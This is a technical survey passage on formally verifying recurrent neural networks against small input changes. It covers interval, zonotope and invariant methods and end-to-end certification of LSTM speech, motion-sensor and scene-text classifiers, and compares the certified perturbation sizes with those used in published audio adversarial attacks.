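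LSTMs and GRUs behave differently because their gates and candidates depend on the previous state through weights that can be positive or negative. Xie and Alanwar built a two-unit LSTM in which the effect of any perturbation fades, yet the interval box grows to a width of at least 0.94 for every ε above zero. With ε = 0.01, the box reaches half its limiting width after 14 steps. Making ε a million times smaller delays this only to step 90. The gates in this LSTM are constant, so the failure comes entirely from the mixed signs in the recurrent weights. In their trained LSTMs and GRUs, the effect of a small change typically faded as the network read more words, while the corresponding interval errors grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

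### Zonotopes with a fixed budget

Xie and Alanwar also ran their single-word test at distances of up to 1,024 words from the end, with 1,024 neutral words before each film review. Intervals certified nothing at a distance of 64, and even at 16 their median radius was at most 0.012% of its value for the last word.

Zonotopes did much better, but every relaxed operation adds a new shared variable, so an exact record of the errors gets longer with each step. The researchers therefore set a budget for the added variables. After every step, the verifier keeps the ones with the largest weights, up to the budget, and replaces the rest with a box. The "reach" in the table is the largest tested distance up to which at least half the reviews keep a tenth of the last word's radius. The times are for one bound at a distance of 1,024, the longest tested.

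| Budget | GRU reach | GRU time, seconds | LSTM reach | LSTM time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 4.9 | 16 | 5.5 |
| 512 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.7 | 128 | 7.5 |
| 2,048 | 128 | 9.5 | 512 | 10.8 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 17.9 | 1,024 | 19.5 |
| 8,192 | 1,024 | 41.2 | 1,024 | 37.2 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 48.0 | 1,024 | 70.8 |

The GRU barely met the criterion at a budget of 8,192, with 51% of reviews at the longest distance. At a budget of 16,384, the share was 76%.

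At shorter distances, the largest budget was enough to keep every variable, so the only remaining loss came from relaxing the nonlinear functions. With that budget, the GRU's median radius at a distance of 128 was 29% of its value for the last word, and the LSTM's at a distance of 64 was 65%. With a budget of 256, the GRU's median radius at 128 was zero. Most of the collapse at small budgets therefore comes from discarding dependence between neurons rather than from the bounds on individual gates, so improving those bounds alone would not prevent it.

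Xie and Alanwar caution that these results do not show that a fixed budget is enough for sequences of every length. A reach that grows with the budget is equally consistent with no fixed budget being enough. The experiment used one trained network of each kind, about 50 reviews and seven distances. Xie and Alanwar had also predicted that a budget of 2,048 would meet the one-tenth criterion at the longest distance on at least 80% of reviews, but across three trained networks of each kind, it did so on none of the reviews for the GRUs and on 14% to 58.5% for the LSTMs.

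### Invariants instead of unrolling

An invariant is a statement about the state that holds at the start and stays true after every step. A verifier that finds a suitable invariant can prove a property by examining a single copy of the cell. In the one-unit example with ε = 0.2, the interval [0.717, 1.283] is an invariant because the linear bounds guarantee that a state in the interval at one step is still in it at the next.

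Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, let the invariant change with time. They illustrate this with a network that computes

hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where h starts at 0 and every xₜ lies in [−3, 3]. The property is that h stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the state before step t is at most 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1. If it holds at step t, the new state is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, as the invariant requires for the next step. At t = 5 this gives h ≤ 15, which proves the property.

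Their tool, RnnVerify, automates both parts of this argument. It replaces the stored state with an ordinary input, adds the time t as another input, and uses the invariant to constrain both. The resulting feedforward network is only one neuron larger than the original. The verifier Marabou then checks whether the invariant still holds after one step and whether the property follows from it. If the invariant fails, RnnVerify loosens it, and if it is too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify tightens it. When several units affect one another, changing the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to choose all the bounds together.

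On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool did not finish within 24 hours. On six larger networks, each with two to eight recurrent units per layer, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties, or 67%. The properties covered 2 to 20 steps and input changes of up to 0.01. Each compared the winning speaker only with the runner-up, so a proof does not rule out a win by one of the other 18 speakers. RnnVerify generally proved fewer properties for longer sequences, because the bounds in its invariants widen in proportion to the number of steps, while the neurons' values usually do not grow much. Its invariants therefore hold up to a chosen number of steps but don't provide one useful bound for sequences of any length.

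An invariant can also describe how several neurons depend on each other. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, studied a ReLU network with seven neurons that imitates a decision-making experiment over 110 steps. Their verifier tracks the possible states as a collection of polytopes and tries to enlarge one until another step cannot lead outside it. If the enlarged polytope is also safe, the verifier can stop tracking it. This method settled 27 of 30 test cases, compared with 23 without invariants. In the other three, the polytopes acquired about 100,000 faces within 15 steps.

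### Agents that run indefinitely

A recurrent controller may run indefinitely. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, propose mixed-integer methods for verifying such controllers with and without a limit on the number of time steps. For a fixed number of steps, their sound and complete method computes each layer's possible states from those of the previous step, which needs fewer variables than unrolling the whole network again.

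Hosseini and Lomuscio use an inductive argument for properties that must always hold, such as a vehicle staying in its lane. The verifier computes every action the controller could take while the environment is in a safe state, and checks that each one leads to another safe state. If so, the system stays safe forever. The method is sound but incomplete, because the check may include combinations of memory and environment that never occur together. They report no experiments, so the method's practical limits are unknown.

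These invariant and mixed-integer methods handle only ReLU cells. A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU exactly, and a ReLU layer turns a polytope into a finite collection of polytopes. Sigmoid, tanh and gate products are curved and have no such exact description. A verifier could approximate them piece by piece, but it would lose completeness and need many pieces for every product. Jacoby and colleagues expect their approach to extend to LSTMs and GRUs but leave this to future work.

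It is easy to find an invariant for a gated cell but hard to find a useful one. The limits of [−1, 1] on a GRU's state are already an invariant, and Xie and Alanwar prove that every LSTM with bounded inputs also has a bounded invariant box. In their normally trained word-level networks, their search found no such box for the LSTMs on any review. The GRUs' boxes were so wide that the median lower bound on the margin was about −15 even without a perturbation.

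### Training for long sequences

In RNN-Guard's tests on short film reviews, training LSTMs against their own bounds greatly raised the share of reviews that could be certified. Xie and Alanwar had less success with longer sequences. They used interval bounds to train LSTMs and GRUs on reviews of up to 512 words, in which an attacker may replace words with synonyms. Every network ended up giving the same answer to all reviews, which was correct for 47.4% of them. The two results do not conflict, because interval bounds are looser than RNN-Guard's combined domain and the attacks are different.

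Xie and Alanwar also identified a flaw in training Mamba and minGRU on short inputs. A memory entry that decays slowly also takes in little at each step. Training can therefore reduce the errors measured on a short sequence by making the memory slower, even though the errors still build up over a long one. To fix this, they trained with bounds that cover any number of repetitions of the preceding text, and limited the memory to about 512 words. The minGRU networks then reached an average accuracy of 83.7%, with certificates for any number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews. Two of the three Mamba networks trained this way fell below 78% accuracy.

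The limit on memory also restricts what a network can do. After reading 4,096 neutral words, the minGRU networks retained no detectable trace of the review. On a separate memory task, both kinds of network kept their certificates and most of their memory only when the limit was twice the span they had to remember.

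## Certifying speech, sensor and text classifiers end to end

A speech classifier usually converts the raw waveform into a short sequence of frequency measurements before passing it to its LSTM, so a guarantee about the sound has to cover both the conversion and the network. In 2021, Ryou and colleagues extended Prover to cover both steps and produced the first certificates for realistic LSTM speech classifiers.

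### Measuring a change to a sound

A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers that give the height of the sound wave at regular intervals. Prover limits the change to each sample in decibels, a measure it takes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. The level of a signal s depends on its loudest sample,

dB(s) = max over i of 20·log₁₀|sᵢ|,

and the level of a change δ relative to s is dB(δ) − dB(s). Each 20 dB is a factor of ten, so a limit of −80 dB lets every sample change by up to 1/10,000 of the loudest one. The perturbation region is still a box around the input. Its radius ε varies between recordings, but within one recording it is the same in the pauses as in the loudest syllable.

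### Four stages of preprocessing

The classifier cuts the waveform into frames, which often overlap. Within each frame, it subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample to weaken the low frequencies, then fades out both ends. For each frequency, a Fourier transform then computes two weighted sums of the samples, the real and imaginary parts. The squares of these two sums add up to the energy at that frequency. A set of filters adds up the energies in bands spaced according to human hearing (the Mel scale), and the classifier takes the logarithm of each total.

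Ryou and colleagues regroup these steps into four stages, where S is the waveform cut into frames:

| Stage | Computation | Contents | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y = S·M₁ | subtraction, fading, Fourier transform | exact |
| 2 | θ = Y², entry by entry | squares | two lines |
| 3 | E = θ·M₂ | real plus imaginary part, Mel filters | exact |
| 4 | X = log E, entry by entry | logarithm | two lines |

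The matrices M₁ and M₂ are fixed, so stages 1 and 3 are ordinary weighted sums. Only the square and the logarithm need new bounds, which simple formulas give without a linear program.

### The square

Let x be an entry of Y with concrete bounds l and u. The upper line is the chord (u + l)x − ul, which is valid because

(u + l)x − ul − x² = (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0.

Any tangent works as the lower line. The tangent at a point p is 2px − p², which lies below the curve by (x − p)². The area between the tangent and the curve is smallest when p is the midpoint of the interval, which gives the line (u + l)x − (u + l)²/4.

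This tangent can be negative, although a square cannot. On [1, 5], for example, it is 6x − 9, which equals −3 at x = 1. In a feedforward network such a bound would only be loose, but here the next nonlinear step is a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers. Other frequencies in the same filter might make the total positive, but this is not guaranteed.

When l is positive, the midpoint tangent is negative at l whenever u > 3l. Prover then moves the point of contact to the left until the line's height at l equals a small threshold δ (a number here, not the change to the signal). Solving 2pl − p² = δ gives

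p = l + √(l² − δ).

With δ = 0 this is p = 2l, so on [1, 5] the new line is 4x − 4, which is 0 at x = 1 and positive after that. It is looser at x = 5, where it reaches 16, compared with 21 for the earlier line and 25 for the square. The experiments used δ = 10⁻⁵ to keep rounding errors from pushing the bound below zero. The construction is mirrored for negative intervals.

If the interval contains 0 or comes within √δ of it, the lower line is 0. When this happens to every entry that a filter adds up, the lower bound on the energy is also 0, and the logarithm has no finite lower bound. A proof then needs a positive lower bound from another source, such as a small constant that the classifier adds to the energy before taking the logarithm.

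### The logarithm

The logarithm curves downward, so the chord is now the lower line:

log(l) + (x − l)·log(u/l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, 2x/(u + l) − 1 + log((u + l)/2). Ryou and colleagues give this formula correctly but describe the line as parallel to the chord, which is true for the square but not for the logarithm. A line parallel to the chord through the curve's midpoint would cross the curve, so it would not be an upper bound. On [1, 3], for example, that line is at 0.638 when x = 1.9, where the logarithm is 0.642.

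The logarithm makes quiet sounds much harder to certify than loud ones. Suppose a change to the waveform can move a Fourier coefficient by 0.01. If the coefficient is 1, the logarithm of its square varies over a range of only 0.04, but if the coefficient is 0.02, the range is 2.2. Because ε depends on the loudest sample in the recording, a change that is negligible in a vowel can dominate the measurements in a pause.

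### Spoken digits and speech commands

The first test used the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, which contains recordings of six speakers saying digits. The network had a layer of 40 ReLU neurons followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units, and it classified 83.6% of recordings correctly. The audio had 8,000 samples per second. Each frame covered 256 samples and started 200 samples after the previous one, so recordings averaged 14.7 frames. Prover bounds a margin by substituting back through the LSTM, the ReLU layer and all four preprocessing stages until the expression contains only waveform samples.

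With single planes, Prover certified 86% of the first 100 correctly classified recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. Learned weights helped most at −70 dB, the largest perturbation tested, where they doubled the certified share.

Ryou and colleagues then replaced the lines for the square and the logarithm with intervals. The share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB, although they computed the bounds inside the LSTM in the same way. Intervals discard the dependence between frequency measurements, which arises because each sample affects every frequency in its frame and neighbouring frames share 56 samples.

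The second test used Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of 35 different words. Warden (2018) describes it as a dataset for training small models that listen on a phone for a trigger word. The network had two LSTM layers of 50 units and an accuracy of 80%. With learned weights, Prover certified 75% of correctly classified recordings at a limit of −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. If these recordings are typical, about 60% of all recordings are both correctly classified and certified at −110 dB, and about 37% at −100 dB.

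Speech Commands is harder partly because each proof needs 34 margins instead of nine. The certified share also falls quickly as the limit rises. When Lin and colleagues reran Prover with single planes to compare it with DeepPrism, it certified 44% at −100 dB, 14% at −90 dB and 3% at −80 dB.

### Motion sensors

The largest network tested with Prover had four LSTM layers of 256 units each. It recognised six human activities with 88% accuracy from acceleration and rotation measured 50 times a second. The classifier read the signal in half-second windows, and Ryou and colleagues limited the rotation data to six seconds. At every perturbation size, Prover certified more recordings with learned weights than with single planes.

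Proofs for activity recognition took less time than those for the much smaller speech networks. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes, since six activities require proving only five margins.

For sensors, random noise is often a more realistic concern than an attacker. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) studies how noise affects networks that estimate the charge of a lithium-ion battery and the remaining life of a turbine engine. It uses star sets, another way to represent sets of neuron values. Because these networks output a number instead of a class, the verifier must prove a limit on the estimate's error or variation rather than a positive margin.

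### Reading text in photographs

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) reuses Prover's LSTM bounds in a verifier for scene text recognition, the task of reading words in photographs, such as those on street signs. The recognition model straightens the image, extracts a sequence of features with a convolutional network, passes them through an LSTM and decodes the result into letters. STR-Cert extends DeepPoly with bounds for the straightening step and the decoders.

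One decoder assigns a letter or a blank to each frame, merges repeated letters and removes the blanks, so "c-aa-t" becomes "cat". Changing one of the two a's to a blank doesn't change the word. STR-Cert therefore lists the labels that the bounds cannot exclude in each frame and checks that every combination gives the same word. If any frame has more than three possible labels, at least one of them must change the word, so the proof fails immediately. Proofs usually fail this way because the LSTM bounds loosen from frame to frame.

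A second decoder uses another LSTM and attention, which weights the features differently for each letter. Shao and colleagues also tested a Vision Transformer, which has no recurrent layers and predicts all the letters in parallel. The table gives the share of images certified, averaged over six image collections, with 200 correctly read images from each.

| Model | LSTM layers | ε = 0.001, % | ε = 0.003, % | ε = 0.005, % | Seconds per image |
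|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame decoder | 1 | 96.8 | 72.7 | 39.5 | 49 |
| Attention decoder | 2 | 90.7 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 92 |
| Vision Transformer | 0 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 55.4 | 14 |

The model with one LSTM layer did as well as the transformer at the two smaller radii and fell behind only at 0.005. Shao and colleagues attribute the steeper decline to the gate products and to errors that build up as the LSTM unfolds. The certified share also dropped sharply for both LSTM models on words of more than nine letters, and the attention decoder rarely succeeded at eleven or more.

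They also found it infeasible to certify more than one LSTM layer before the decoder, whereas large text-recognition systems usually stack several bidirectional layers. Prover's four-layer motion network is consistent with this finding because it has only six classes and gives one answer per recording instead of one per letter.

### How small the certified changes are

Published attacks on speech systems use far larger changes than Prover can certify. Carlini and Wagner made a speech-to-text system transcribe any phrase they chose, using changes that averaged −31 dB and were mostly between −45 and −15 dB. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a Speech Commands classifier by altering only the eight lowest bits of some 16-bit samples. They made the classifier output a wrong word of their choice in 87% of cases, and some wrong word every time. In a listening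 test, people still heard the original word 89% of the time.

The table puts these changes on one scale. The third column assumes a 16-bit recording whose loudest sample reaches the maximum of 32,768 steps.

| Level, dB | Share of loudest sample | Steps | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −31 | 1/35 | 924 | average change in Carlini and Wagner's attack |
| −42 | 1/128 | 255 | largest change in Alzantot and colleagues' attack |
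| −70 | 1/3,162 | 10 | largest change in Prover's digit tests |
| −90 | 1/31,623 | 1.0 | 86% of digits certified with single planes |
| −100 | 1/100,000 | 0.33 | 46% of speech commands certified |
| −110 | 1/316,228 | 0.10 | 75% of speech commands certified |

At −100 dB, no sample can change by even one step. If the waveform entering the preprocessing consists of 16-bit whole numbers, the perturbation region contains no other recording, and running the network once would establish the same thing as the proof. The Speech Commands results therefore show that the method can handle the whole chain, but they offer no practical protection. The digit results at −80 and −70 dB cover other recordings, but only ones that differ by a few steps per sample.

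The same check applies to STR-Cert. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so only the radius of 0.005 is large enough to change a pixel to a neighbouring value.

The gap between the changes Prover certifies as safe and the changes used in attacks does not measure how loose Prover's bounds are, because the attacks targeted different networks and forcing a whole chosen sentence should take a larger change than causing any single error. An attack on Prover's own networks would give a proper upper limit on the size of change that could be certified.

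Randomised smoothing, a different approach, certifies larger changes on the same data. It adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), smoothing gave the right answer and a certificate for about 92% of Speech Commands recordings. At the highest noise level, the median certificate covered changes whose total energy was at least 66 dB below the recording's. This includes every change Prover allows at −100 dB, unless the recording's peak is more than 34 dB above its average level. However, the guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to the original network. According to the paper, any processing after the noise is added can also affect which changes the certificate covers.

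### Real changes outside the region

Many harmless changes to a sound are large when measured sample by sample. Raising the volume by 1% changes the loudest sample by −40 dB, about 30 times the largest limit Prover tested. An echo at 1% of the original's strength can change a sample just as much. Delaying a pure 440 Hz tone by one sample, an eighth of a millisecond, changes samples by up to 34% of the peak. Speaking faster shifts every later sound, so the result is even further outside the tested region.

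The decibel limit does not closely track audibility either. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid their changes under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, where people cannot hear them. A single limit for all samples ignores this effect. DeepPoly also accepts boxes with a separate limit for each input, like those in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), so a verifier could allow larger changes in loud passages than in pauses.

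Ryou and colleagues tested only boxes around the waveform, but some of the excluded changes could easily be described by a single parameter. A volume change v turns each sample sᵢ into (1 + v)sᵢ, and an echo with fixed delay d and strength a adds a·sᵢ₋d. Both are linear in their parameter, so a verifier could use v or a as its only input and the first preprocessing stage would remain exact. Changes of speed are not linear and would need fitted linear bounds, like those DeepG uses for rotated images.

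Changes such as rotation can be hard to certify for a larger system. Shao and colleagues divided the angles into small ranges, as DeepPoly's developers had done for one handwritten digit, but could not certify any text image in a reasonable time. They estimate that certifying with a finer division could take weeks per image.

In text, a small box around a word's embedding may contain no other word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) instead starts from a list of allowed replacements and computes intervals that contain all of them. Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two replacements have (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.5). The smallest box containing all three measures 0.5 by 0.5, while a box centered on the original word with equal radius in every direction would have to measure 1 by 1. Even the smaller box contains many points that correspond to no word.

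A large enough radius can cover real word substitutions without a list of them. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves for some texts and networks that replacing any one word with any other leaves the classification unchanged. But Zhang and colleagues point out that most practical attacks change several words together. Inserting or deleting a word changes the length of the sequence, so no box around the original embeddings can include the new sequence.
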